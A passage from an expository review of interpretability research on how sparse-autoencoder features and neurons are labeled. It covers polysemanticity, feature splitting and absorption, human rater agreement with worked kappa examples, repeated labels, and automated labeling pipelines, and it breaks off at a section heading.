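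*SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a rival labeling method, describes two cases of this kind. One feature had a Neuronpedia label about web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. Another was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. That label was true of the examples, since "hates" is such a verb, but it also covered thousands of words unrelated to the feature. The paper uses both cases to illustrate the benefits of its method, so they provide little evidence of how common such labels are.

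### What to ask about the examples

Anyone relying on a label should check whether the examples came from text similar to the text on which the feature will be used. A label based on web pages may not hold for transcripts of an AI agent writing code.

The length of the snippets matters too. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature that was inactive on more than a tenth of its own examples after those examples were shortened. This removed 51% of features in the smaller Gemma SAEs and 79% in the largest. These features probably often depended on earlier text that someone reading the snippets could not see. Because of the filter, the team's sensitivity figures mostly describe common and fairly simple features.

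It also helps to know what share of a feature's activations the examples represent. A dashboard that shows examples from equal intervals could print the number of tokens in each interval, to show whether a neat set of examples represents half of the activations or a thousandth.

Checking for text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature matters more for some uses than for others. Someone steering a model by turning a feature up may not need this check. But if a monitoring system relies on a feature labeled "harmful requests", a harmful request that doesn't activate the feature will look safe.

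## Deciding whether a feature has one meaning or several

Even with a good set of examples, a rater has to decide whether they belong together. A feature that activates on Alcatraz, the Presidio and the Golden Gate Bridge could represent three places or one concept, San Francisco landmarks, and its activations would be the same either way. Calling a feature polysemantic means saying that the things it responds to are unrelated, and people can disagree about that after reading the same examples.

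### Cats, cars and Korean text

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network Inception v1, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues cite it alongside a neuron in their own language model that responds to Korean text, HTTP requests, citations and dialogue. In both cases, the inputs that activate the neuron look unrelated.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, re-examined the cat-and-car neuron and concluded that it responds to a V shape common to both. Cats and cars are unrelated as objects, but an image network receives only pixels, and parts of the two outlines may be similar.

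Almost any two things have something in common, so a unifying label like this needs testing on new cases. If the neuron responds to V shapes, it should also respond to the neckline of a sweater or the flap of an envelope. If it doesn't, "cat faces and car fronts" is the better label and the neuron is polysemantic. It is harder to find a single meaning for the mixed-text neuron. "Text that doesn't look like ordinary English prose" would cover most of its list, but it would also cover source code, tables and Arabic, so the label is right only if the neuron responds to those too.

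### Goodfire's reinterpretation

The V shape is part of a larger argument that Cammarata made in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026, claiming that most of the field had misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. Under the superposition hypothesis, the mixture of concepts in a neuron is largely arbitrary, so researchers can learn little from it. Cammarata argues that concepts usually share a neuron because they are related, and calls the process that brings them together recursive generalization. During training, a neuron begins to respond to things close to what it already responds to, and then to things close to those. One neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

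A rater who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call this neuron polysemantic, while one who also saw "diy" might not. A long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any set of meanings, but if such a chain explains a neuron's meanings, the steps should appear in order during training. Cammarata retrained the original Inception v1, followed the least legible neurons, and found them growing into "reasonable, adjacent territory", although deciding what counted as adjacent still required judgment.

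The essay also reconsiders the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature in Inception v1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the network. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. In smaller ones, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This counts against superposition in that model, because if a shortage of neurons forced unrelated concepts together, neurons in the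 smaller networks should have combined more of them. But it doesn't show that neurons in general have one meaning. In Bricken and colleagues' example of a single on-off neuron, training favored a neuron with several meanings even without superposition.

The essay gives preliminary figures for an open language model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the standard for success have all changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much more interpretable neurons have become.

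Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing", for example whether closely related idioms in two languages count once or twice. It also depends on how weak an activation a rater will consider. A neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, and raters could disagree about whether these are offshoots of one meaning or separate meanings. Some of this neuron's activations looked unrelated only because the tool showed just the text before each one, and the next word was often "boat".

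Cammarata thinks the exact number of meanings matters little compared with why they share a neuron. This view is sensible for someone studying how networks learn, but less helpful for someone using the neuron to find text about the Titanic, who will also get text about steam engines whatever the reason.

Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it benefits if people believe that networks are readable. But its *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced an image editor that runs on an SAE, the approach that the essay criticizes, so the new position is not simply an advertisement for the old products.

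### Sorting a neuron's activity into modes

In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) take a more systematic approach. They accept that calling a neuron monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept, so they ask first what the neuron does in the network, and only then whether the texts that activate it are similar in meaning.

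To decide whether a neuron has one meaning or several, the team traces which earlier neurons drive an activation and which later neurons use the result. They group these traces, which they call subcircuits, into clusters called modes and give each mode a short description. Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. In the model they studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming share of their effect. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The team says that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

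This is one way to give a unit several descriptions without deciding in advance whether the texts are related. But anyone who clusters subcircuits still has to decide how different two of them must be to count as separate modes, and when one mode is dominant enough to ignore the rest. A looser rule for grouping subcircuits gives fewer modes. Finding few modes per neuron is evidence that neurons are special only if random directions have more, so the counts need to be compared with the paper's random-direction baselines. Bolukbasi and colleagues found themes in random directions of BERT as often as in its neurons.

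The results also mainly concern strong activations. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's experts (the subnetworks among which it divides its tokens), the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. That is a good reason to concentrate on the stronger activations, but doing so excludes much of the range in which neurons like the Titanic one look mixed.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Another model used these to predict whether a neuron would be active on a passage, with 95% accuracy, but the comparison was with random text, so a label as broad as "base64" could also have done well. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

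*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

Two posts on the forum LessWrong raised more specific objections. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the Goodfire results were based on, and suggested trying gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The question is fair, because the apparent meaning of BERT's neurons changed from one collection of texts to the next.

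inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if every neuron had one meaning, explaining a single token would therefore take more descriptions as models grew. These measurements do not test the 90% figure, for which inneratom-ai plans a separate labeling study.

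Work from Anthropic's fellowship program supports Goodfire's view. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judged neurons by what they add to a model's output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama 3.1 model adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Most raters would call this neuron polysemantic if they judged it by its inputs, which cover password cracking and the Bible, but it has one meaning when judged by its output. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John".

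### How features split and get absorbed

With SAE features there is a further complication, because researchers choose how many features to train, and this affects how finely the SAE divides a concept. The base64 feature that became three in a larger SAE is an example of feature splitting. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain how this can happen with an example about pets. Suppose that a model has one direction for pets, to which it adds another for dogs or for cats. What an SAE learns depends on how many features it can spare for this family:

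| Features available | What the SAE learns | Is one feature active on all pets? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Pet, with a little dog and cat mixed in | Yes |
| Two | Pet plus dog; pet plus cat | No |
| Three | Pet; dog; cat | Yes |

If the autoencoder has one feature, a rater would label it "pets" and call it monosemantic. With two, the general feature splits into two specific features. Both still include the pet direction, but neither represents pets in general. With three, the general feature returns alongside the specific ones.

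A strong sparsity penalty can prevent that last step even when there is room for three features. Suppose the directions for pet and dog are perpendicular and have length one, and a text about a dog contains one unit of each. Separate pet and dog features reproduce the resulting vector with activations of 1 and 1, which add up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces it with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. Both reconstructions are exact, but the combined feature has the smaller penalty. This advantage depends on the two strengths rising and falling together. If a text contains one unit of pet and only 0.2 of dog, the combined feature can't match the vector exactly.

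In feature absorption, a general feature remains but is inactive on some of its inputs, where more specific features are active instead. Peng and colleagues found an example involving inputs that begin with the letter "a" when they trained SAEs on a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 2,048 features, a general "a" feature was active on every input beginning with "ah", but on only 24% of those beginning with "ab", 34% of those with "ap" and 39% of those with "as". Separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on 78–89% of their own inputs. In the smallest SAE, with 512 features, a single feature was active on at least 87% of each group. In the largest, with 131,072, a general feature was again active on at least 93% of each group.

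Someone labeling the general feature at the middle size would probably write "begins with a" and consider it monosemantic. The label would fit the examples, but the examples would not show which words beginning with "a" fail to activate the feature. The simplest accurate description is a rule with exceptions, so whether the feature has one meaning matters little here.

Splitting can also change how a rater judges a broad feature. In an SAE with 4,096 features, Peng and colleagues found one that was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films and toys. It was also active on "what is ctrl t in photoshop?" and on a sentence about Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*. A rater who knows that Ctrl+T is Photoshop's transform command could reasonably label all this "things to do with transforming", while one who doesn't might take the Photoshop query for noise.

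The largest SAE has separate features for the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, compositions of mathematical transformations, and change in general. A question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons activates the franchise feature but not the feature for the word "transform". The smaller SAE's feature looks like a mixture compared with these, and Peng and colleagues call it polysemantic. Its activations haven't changed, but the rater can now compare it with the larger SAE's finer set of concepts.

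### Whether there are smallest units

If SAEs of increasing size eventually reached a fixed set of basic features, researchers could settle such cases by looking up which basic features make up a broad one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find such a set. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it can be broken down further).

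One test of completeness moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction added information the smaller SAE had been missing, while one that made it worse repeated information already there. For GPT-2, 657 of the features in a 1,536-feature SAE had no close match in a 768-feature SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". A larger SAE therefore adds new concepts as well as dividing old ones.

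To test whether features were atomic, the team trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the directions of the first one's features. It describes each feature as a sum of parts. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts for Android, the operating system, included mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

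A meta-SAE is another way to give one feature several descriptions, and the researchers largely decide how many. Leask and colleagues set the average at four pieces per feature in advance but let the number vary between features. A feature would therefore tend to split into several pieces even if it had no natural divisions. The pieces also captured only about 55% of the variation in the original feature directions.

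A feature can have several parts without being polysemantic. The Einstein feature is active where its parts combine in one man, and few people would say it has six meanings. The "transform" feature is active when any one of its parts is present, so its label has to be either a list or something very broad. Decomposing a feature's direction gives much the same result in both cases, so someone has to look at which texts activate the feature to tell them apart.

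Leask and colleagues conclude that larger SAEs will probably not produce a canonical set of features, and that the choice of size is subjective. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that a model builds each vector from a few features out of a very large fixed set. They prove that, if the features occur in varied enough combinations, any smaller set that still describes every vector exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. They compare this to someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. Describing a tree on its own would then take that word and a second one meaning "no sidewalk".

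From this theory they derive three predictions, and tested them on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models:

- Many features of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the feature directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different text should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of SAEs, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data.
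- Large SAEs should contain both general and specific features. For prefixes, places and species, the best matches at every level of generality came from the two largest sizes. One SAE had features for food, potatoes and hash browns.

The predictions held, which is evidence against the common belief that features only get narrower as an SAE grows. But the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both papers attribute combined features to overly strict sparsity. Peng and colleagues found that the dip in their "a" feature disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many features at once as the largest ones. Leask and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 grew from 768 features to 98,304, while the average number active on a token only rose from 35 to 44. If Peng and colleagues are right, features like "Einstein" may be combined partly because the SAEs could use so few features at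 a time. This isn't yet known, because Peng and colleagues tested embedding models and left the internal activity of language models for future work.

Their theory also leaves part of the decision to judgment. They count two directions as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. This is far above chance, but it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, and features that far apart may need different labels. Leask and colleagues also used 0.7 for GPT-2, but 0.4 for Gemma 2, after looking at their data. When Peng and colleagues break down the "transform" feature, they treat the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the basic ones, but a still larger SAE might divide one of these, the Transformers franchise, into films and toys.

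Still, the theory suggests a way to check a broad label. If a feature for potatoes remains in larger SAEs next to one for hash browns, its breadth is probably part of its meaning. If a feature breaks up as the SAE grows and nothing like it returns, as the theory predicts for "transform", it was probably a mixture. This check requires several SAEs of different sizes for the same model, with suitable sparsity, so a labeler with a dashboard for only one SAE can't do it.

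## Human rating studies and how far raters agree

To measure how interpretable an SAE's features are overall, researchers usually pick features at random, have people rate them, and report the average. The average can look steady even when raters would disagree about many individual features. Measuring that disagreement requires at least two people to rate the same features independently, which most early studies did not do.

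### The 14-point rubric

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgment of interpretability. Two members of the team, Nick Turner and Adam Jermyn, wrote a rubric to turn that judgment into a number. The rater forms an interpretation of a feature from the tokens it promotes and from its examples at all levels of activation, then scores the five things listed in the table. The table also shows scores that three imaginary raters might give to A/1/1544, the feature for base64 strings that encode readable text.

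| What the rater scores | Range | "Base64" | "Base64", with gaps noticed | "Base64 that encodes text" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| How well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Whether a gap in effect size separates the promoted tokens that fit from those that don't | 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
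| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 0–14 | 13 | 11 | 14 |

The ranges add up to 15, but the highest possible total is 14. A rater can give the point for a gap in effect size only when some promoted tokens don't fit, and then the score for promoted tokens can't be a perfect 3.

A rater who stops at "base64" gives the feature 13 points, although the label fits two other features equally well. A rater who notices that the feature skips many base64 tokens becomes less confident and gives it 11, and one who works out the real rule gives it 14. Closer inspection can therefore lower the score, because the rubric covers whether the active tokens fit the label but not whether the feature is active on other text that fits. Turner, Jermyn and Joshua Batson measured the latter, called sensitivity, for Anthropic's features in 2024.

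For the 2023 paper, Jermyn alone scored 412 activation intervals from a random set of 162 features and neurons, or about 2.5 intervals for each, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not guess what it represented. The team considered a feature quite interpretable if it scored above 8, but called this cutoff very subjective.

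The difference between 12 and 0 is so large that another rater would almost certainly have found the features easier to interpret too. The figure of 12 is less certain because it comes from one person, who had helped write the rubric and analyze the features. Someone outside the project might have been less confident or wanted more specific interpretations. Blind scoring also has limits, because anyone familiar with the field might recognize a neuron by its mixture of Korean text, HTTP requests and citations.

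The score also leaves out about 11% of the SAE's 4,096 features. The team excluded 168 that were inactive on all 100 million examples it checked and another 292 that were active on fewer than one in a million. It had found that almost none of these very rare features could be interpreted, so including them would have lowered the average.

A high score doesn't show that the model has learned anything. The team also rated features from an SAE it had trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Some scored 0 and others did better, though not as well as features from the real model, partly because the tokens they promoted made no sense. But a feature that promotes nonsensical tokens loses only the points for that criterion. A feature that is active on every instance of the word "file" could still get full marks for confidence, fit and specificity, for a total of 11 points, well above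 the team's cutoff.

### More raters, but one for each feature

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) used a larger group of raters to test whether the features of their new kind of SAE were as interpretable as those of a standard SAE. In the new SAE, one part of the encoder determines whether a feature is active and another estimates how strongly.

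Five raters judged 150 features from Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. The team had trained SAEs at 15 places in the model, and each rater judged one feature from a gated SAE and one from a standard SAE at each place. The team did the same for Gemma-7B with 12 places and seven raters, one of whom judged twice as many features as the others, for a total of 192. The features came in random order, and the raters did not know which SAE a feature came from. For each feature, they looked for an explanation of its behavior, especially on its top examples, and typed it in if they found one. They then marked the feature as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable.

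The team scored these answers as 2, 1 and 0. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (p = .060). If gated features were no better, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the three kinds of place, the outputs of the model's blocks of neurons, where gated features scored 0.40 higher. The team concluded only that gated features were at least comparable to standard ones.

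This design suits a comparison between two kinds of SAE. Each rater judged equal numbers of both, so a strict rater lowered both averages by about the same amount. But it can't measure agreement, because each feature had only one rater, which left no two explanations of the same feature to compare. With two raters per feature, the same effort would have covered 171 features instead of 342, and the comparison would have been less precise.

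Rajamanoharan and colleagues could still test whether some raters gave higher marks than others. The evidence that they did was stronger for Gemma-7B (p = .03) than for Pythia-2.8B (p = .13). The team called the evidence weak, but also a reminder that rating features remains partly subjective. Even a clear result would be of little use for judging how far raters agree on particular features. Two raters who each approve 60% of features could disagree about up to 80% of them and still look identical in such a test.

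Later in 2024, five raters used much the same procedure to compare gated SAEs with two other designs, TopK and JumpReLU. Each rated one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings, and the three designs scored about equally on interpretability. The pooled ratings again do not show how far two raters would agree on the same feature.

The raters also answered a slightly different question. They saw examples from the whole range of activations and judged whether the feature was mostly monosemantic, while the earlier raters judged whether it had an explanation. Peng and colleagues' "transform" feature can be explained quite well with a list, but many people would say that it has several meanings. The shares of features that passed in the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

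In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), two of the paper's authors rated each feature together. They inspected 30 random features from each of 14 SAEs trained on attention layers, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They set a fairly high bar, requiring, for example, a clear pattern in all 20 of the top examples and in a random sample of weaker ones. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, between 60% and 97% of features passed in each of the 12 layers, with an average of 80%.

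Two people looking together probably make fewer mistakes, since one may spot a pattern the other missed. But they leave only one verdict per feature and no record of how often they disagreed at first. For the layer with the lowest share, Kissane and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 41–77%. That interval accounts for chance in which 30 features were sampled, but it treats every verdict as correct, so it doesn't include how much the verdicts might vary with a different pair of raters. The team warned that its raters could have erred in either direction, by being overconfident about a polysemantic feature or by missing an abstract pattern that is hard to see on a dashboard.

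Most of these raters were researchers in the field. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead used crowdworkers, who rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons. The advantage of features is therefore also visible to people who don't train SAEs. But this result compares group averages, which can consistently favor features even if crowdworkers often disagree about a particular feature.

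The crowdworkers also found random features harder to interpret than features from the team's circuits, which are groups of features that together produce a given behavior. An average for random features may therefore understate how interpretable circuit features are. It is probably more common to overestimate how interpretable random features are, since papers usually show readers the features that matter to a result.

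### Agreement beyond chance

When two people do rate the same features, the share on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose that two raters judge 100 features and each calls 90 of them interpretable:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Rater A: no | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 of the 100 features. But if each had picked 90 features at random, they would both have said yes to about 81 and no to about 1, and so would have agreed on 82 anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

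$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low in this example because the raters rarely rejected the same features. Of the 18 features that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 2, so a list of features to avoid would depend heavily on which rater made it.

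If the raters had each said yes to 50 features and still agreed on 84, kappa would be 0.68. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly everything passes, as is common with SAE features. In three layers of GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues judged 29 of 30 features interpretable. Two independent raters who each rejected one feature would agree on at least 28 of the 30, or 93%. If they rejected different features, kappa would be slightly below zero.

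When there are few bad features, one or two cases can change kappa a great deal, and a low kappa doesn't mean that the raters are poor at recognizing good features. It is best to publish the full table of counts so that readers can work out both kappa and raw agreement.

Agreement was low in the BERT experiment. Bolukbasi and colleagues' two annotators agreed on whether there was a pattern in 62% of the 29 sets of random sentences. Kappa was between 0.14 and 0.26, depending on which annotator saw a pattern in each of the 11 sets they disagreed on. The task was about as hard as it could be, because random sentences usually have no real pattern to find, but a rater whose feature has no obvious meaning is in a similar position.

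### Two researchers and 40 features

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (September 2026) directly measured agreement between people. They had built an AI agent that writes three descriptions of each feature: one of the text that activates it, one of the tokens it promotes when turned up, and one of how the two are connected. For example, one feature in a Gemma 2 model activates on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. The agent described the connection as a step from tourism to particular places.

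Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated the agent's descriptions of 40 features. They saw neither each other's ratings nor the agent's automated scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how well the first two descriptions fit and how plausible the connection was. They also sorted each connection into one of three types:

- Equivalent: the feature is active on a concept and promotes the same concept.
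- Shift: it promotes a different concept, but there is a clear link between the two.
- Break: there is no clear link.

The two researchers agreed closely on how plausible the connections were. Their ratings were within one point of each other for 37 of the 40 features, and the weighted kappa was 0.841. Liu and colleagues weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so a one-point difference counts a sixteenth as much as the maximum difference of four points. When the team treated ratings of 4 and 5 as a pass and the rest as a fail, the two researchers agreed on 37 features, for an unweighted kappa of 0.826.

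The two researchers agreed on the type of connection for only 28 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.576. This kappa is not directly comparable with 0.841, because a choice among named types gets no credit for near misses. The pass-or-fail figure is a fairer comparison, and it is still much higher. So the researchers usually agreed on whether a connection made sense, but less often on its type.

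The published figures also show that the two researchers used the three types in different proportions. If their proportions had been the same, chance agreement would have been at least one third, but 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.576 imply chance agreement of only about 29%. At least some of their disagreement therefore came from a general difference in where they drew the boundaries between types, not just from slips on individual features.

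One of the team's example features is active on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone", which the team counts as equivalent. Another is active on legal citations and promotes "statutes", "enacted" and "amended", which the team counts as a shift. One could argue that both features stay within a single subject, or that both move from a subject to its vocabulary. This ambiguity affects one of the paper's main findings, that 70.7% of 215 features with reliable descriptions were not equivalent. The team sorted those features with the help of a language model and reviewed the results. Another reviewer might have reached a noticeably different percentage, though probably not one that would make shifts rare.

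The sample may have raised agreement on plausibility above what it would be in everyday use. The team deliberately included features with low, middle and high automated scores. Very good and very bad descriptions are easy to tell apart, and a wide spread in quality tends to raise both correlations and kappa. Two people ranking 40 fairly good descriptions would probably agree less. With only two raters, it is also impossible to tell whether either was unusual.

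One researcher's verdicts also matched the automated ones on 38 of the 40 features, and the other's on 37, so each agreed with the agent's scoring about as often as with the other researcher. The team reports no agreement figures for how well the first two descriptions fit. This omission matters because the description of what activates a feature is the closest of the three to an ordinary label.

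### Checking a label and writing one

The two researchers only checked labels that the agent had supplied. In free labeling, a person looks at a feature's examples and writes the label. Two people who agree well when checking labels may agree poorly when writing their own.

Checking a supplied label is easier than writing one because the label tells the rater what to look for. Someone who would never have thought of "base64 that encodes readable text" can decode a few strings and confirm it. A rater is also likely to accept any label that is true, even if a better one exists. For a feature that is most active on "the" in mathematical text, two raters might both accept either "'the' in mathematics" or "predicts a noun phrase in mathematical text", but each might have written a different one if asked for their own label. High agreement on a supplied label therefore shows that raters find it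 acceptable, but not that they would have written it themselves after seeing the examples.

Free labeling has the opposite problem, because it can make people seem to disagree more than they do. Three people who looked at the Space Shuttle feature from the SAEfarer study might write "Space Shuttle", "NASA missions" and "spacecraft, real or fictional". Someone then has to decide whether these count as the same label, which is another subjective judgment. One alternative is to give each label to another person, who uses it to predict which new texts activate the feature. If two labels lead to the same predictions, the difference in wording doesn't matter much. Otherwise, the texts where the predictions differ show what the disagreement is about.

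None of these rating studies compares labels that two people wrote independently for the same SAE feature. Jermyn worked alone, the raters of gated SAEs wrote explanations for different features, the attention-layer raters reached joint verdicts, and the researchers in the 2026 study only checked labels. The evidence on human agreement therefore mostly concerns whether a description is good enough, and we can't infer from it how often two careful people would write the same description.

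That gap matters to anyone who judges a machine's labels against human ones, because they need to know how much the human labels vary. If two experts would often write different labels for the same feature, a machine that writes a third may be no worse than either. The gap matters less to a Neuronpedia visitor who wants to know whether to trust a label, since they can learn a lot from label checking.

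### One label for many features

Marks and colleagues released a collection of free-text labels with their circuits. Experts on the team wrote one short label for each of several hundred features from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. With only one label per feature, the collection can't show how far two labelers agree, but it does give some evidence of how well a label identifies a particular feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often the labels repeated the same wording.

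The 722 features have only 235 different labels. Of these features, 593 (82.1%) share a label with at least one other, and 101 are labeled "plural nouns". The paper's totals for the two models, 470 and 277 less one duplicate, give 746 features rather than 722. Even if the missing 24 all had unique labels, about 79% of the features would still share a label.

McCann also expresses the problem as lost information, measured in bits. One bit is enough to cut the number of possibilities in half. Picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. If a label belongs to only one feature, reading it supplies all 9.5. After reading "plural nouns", someone still has 101 candidates and would need another log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, to find the right one. The average over all the features is:

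$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a \approx 2.85 \text{ bits}$$

Here *n*ₐ is the number of features with label *a*, and *N* is 722. Since 2^2.85 is about 7.2, a reader who knows a feature's label is, on average, about as uncertain which feature it is as someone choosing among seven equally likely features. The label identifies the feature exactly in 129 cases. The label "plural nouns" accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 bits lost, or about a third.

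Labels for a random sample of features would probably repeat less often than these figures suggest. Several of the circuits that Marks and colleagues studied concern subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are" after a long subject. A model needs to keep track of plural nouns to do this, which likely explains why many of the features respond to them.

Many of the repeats also come from different parts of a model. Each layer and component has its own SAE, so a concept used throughout the model will appear in many of them. The 101 features for plural nouns come from 18 of these locations, an average of between five and six each. Giving the location with the label would remove much of the ambiguity. McCann accepts that some repetition may reflect real redundancy in the model rather than a fault in the labels.

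Location doesn't explain all the repeated labels, though. Ten features labeled "she" all come from one location, as do nine labeled "he". The SAE may have split these pronouns by context, as larger SAEs do with "the", in which case the labels omit the context that distinguishes the features.

The labelers had sometimes noticed such differences. They added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of these notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Among the features labeled "plural nouns", they noted that one is active in algebra, another in scientific writing and another in several languages. Anyone who copies only the labels loses these details. Recording both a short label and a longer note for every feature would preserve them but would take more work.

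Counting identical labels also misses some overlap. In this collection, 18 features have the label "promotes plural verbs", 14 have "predicts plural verbs" and 9 have "promotes plural verb forms". These labels seem to mean the same thing, but the count treats them as separate. Wording varied this much within one small team, so comparing labels word for word could understate how far raters agree.

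McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat at least as often as human-written ones, because language models see fewer examples and tend to write brief, general descriptions. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. A language model could also write longer labels than a researcher who is tired after labeling many similar features, such as those for plural nouns.

The paper proposes two remedies. The easier one divides a label's score by the number of features that share it, which would cut the score of "plural nouns" by a factor of 101. This seems too blunt, because a good label would lose half its score as soon as someone gave it to a matching feature in another layer.

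The better remedy is to test whether a label can tell similar features apart. For each feature, the tester finds others that are active on much the same text. A judge then sees the label and two passages, one that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and picks the passage that fits the label better. If both features respond to plural nouns, a judge given the label "plural nouns" would do no better than guessing, even if the label predicts each feature well separately. McCann designed the test for a language model as judge and has not yet run it, but people could also be the judges. Adding it to a study of free labeling would be useful, because two people who both write "plural nouns" agree completely but may still have missed what makes the feature different.

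## Comparing automated scores with human judgment

McCann designed that test for a language model, which could apply it to millions of features. The usual tests of labels are similar. One model writes a label, another uses it to predict where the feature is active, and researchers score the label by the accuracy of the predictions. To find out whether these scores match human judgment, they need people to do part of the same work.

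### From explainer to scorer

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed this method at OpenAI, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 label neurons in GPT-2 and then predict the neurons' activations from the labels. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to SAE features later that year. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which they first released in 2024, made it cheap enough for millions of features and added new kinds of score. Their pipeline has five steps:

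1. Run the model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active.
2. For each feature, give the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B) 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed.
3. Have the explainer write a short label.
4. Give the scorer the label and a new set of texts, and have it predict where the feature is active.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

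The scorer's only information about the feature is its label. A low score can therefore mean that the feature has no clear meaning, that the explainer failed to identify its meaning, or that the scorer misapplied a good label.

### Four kinds of score

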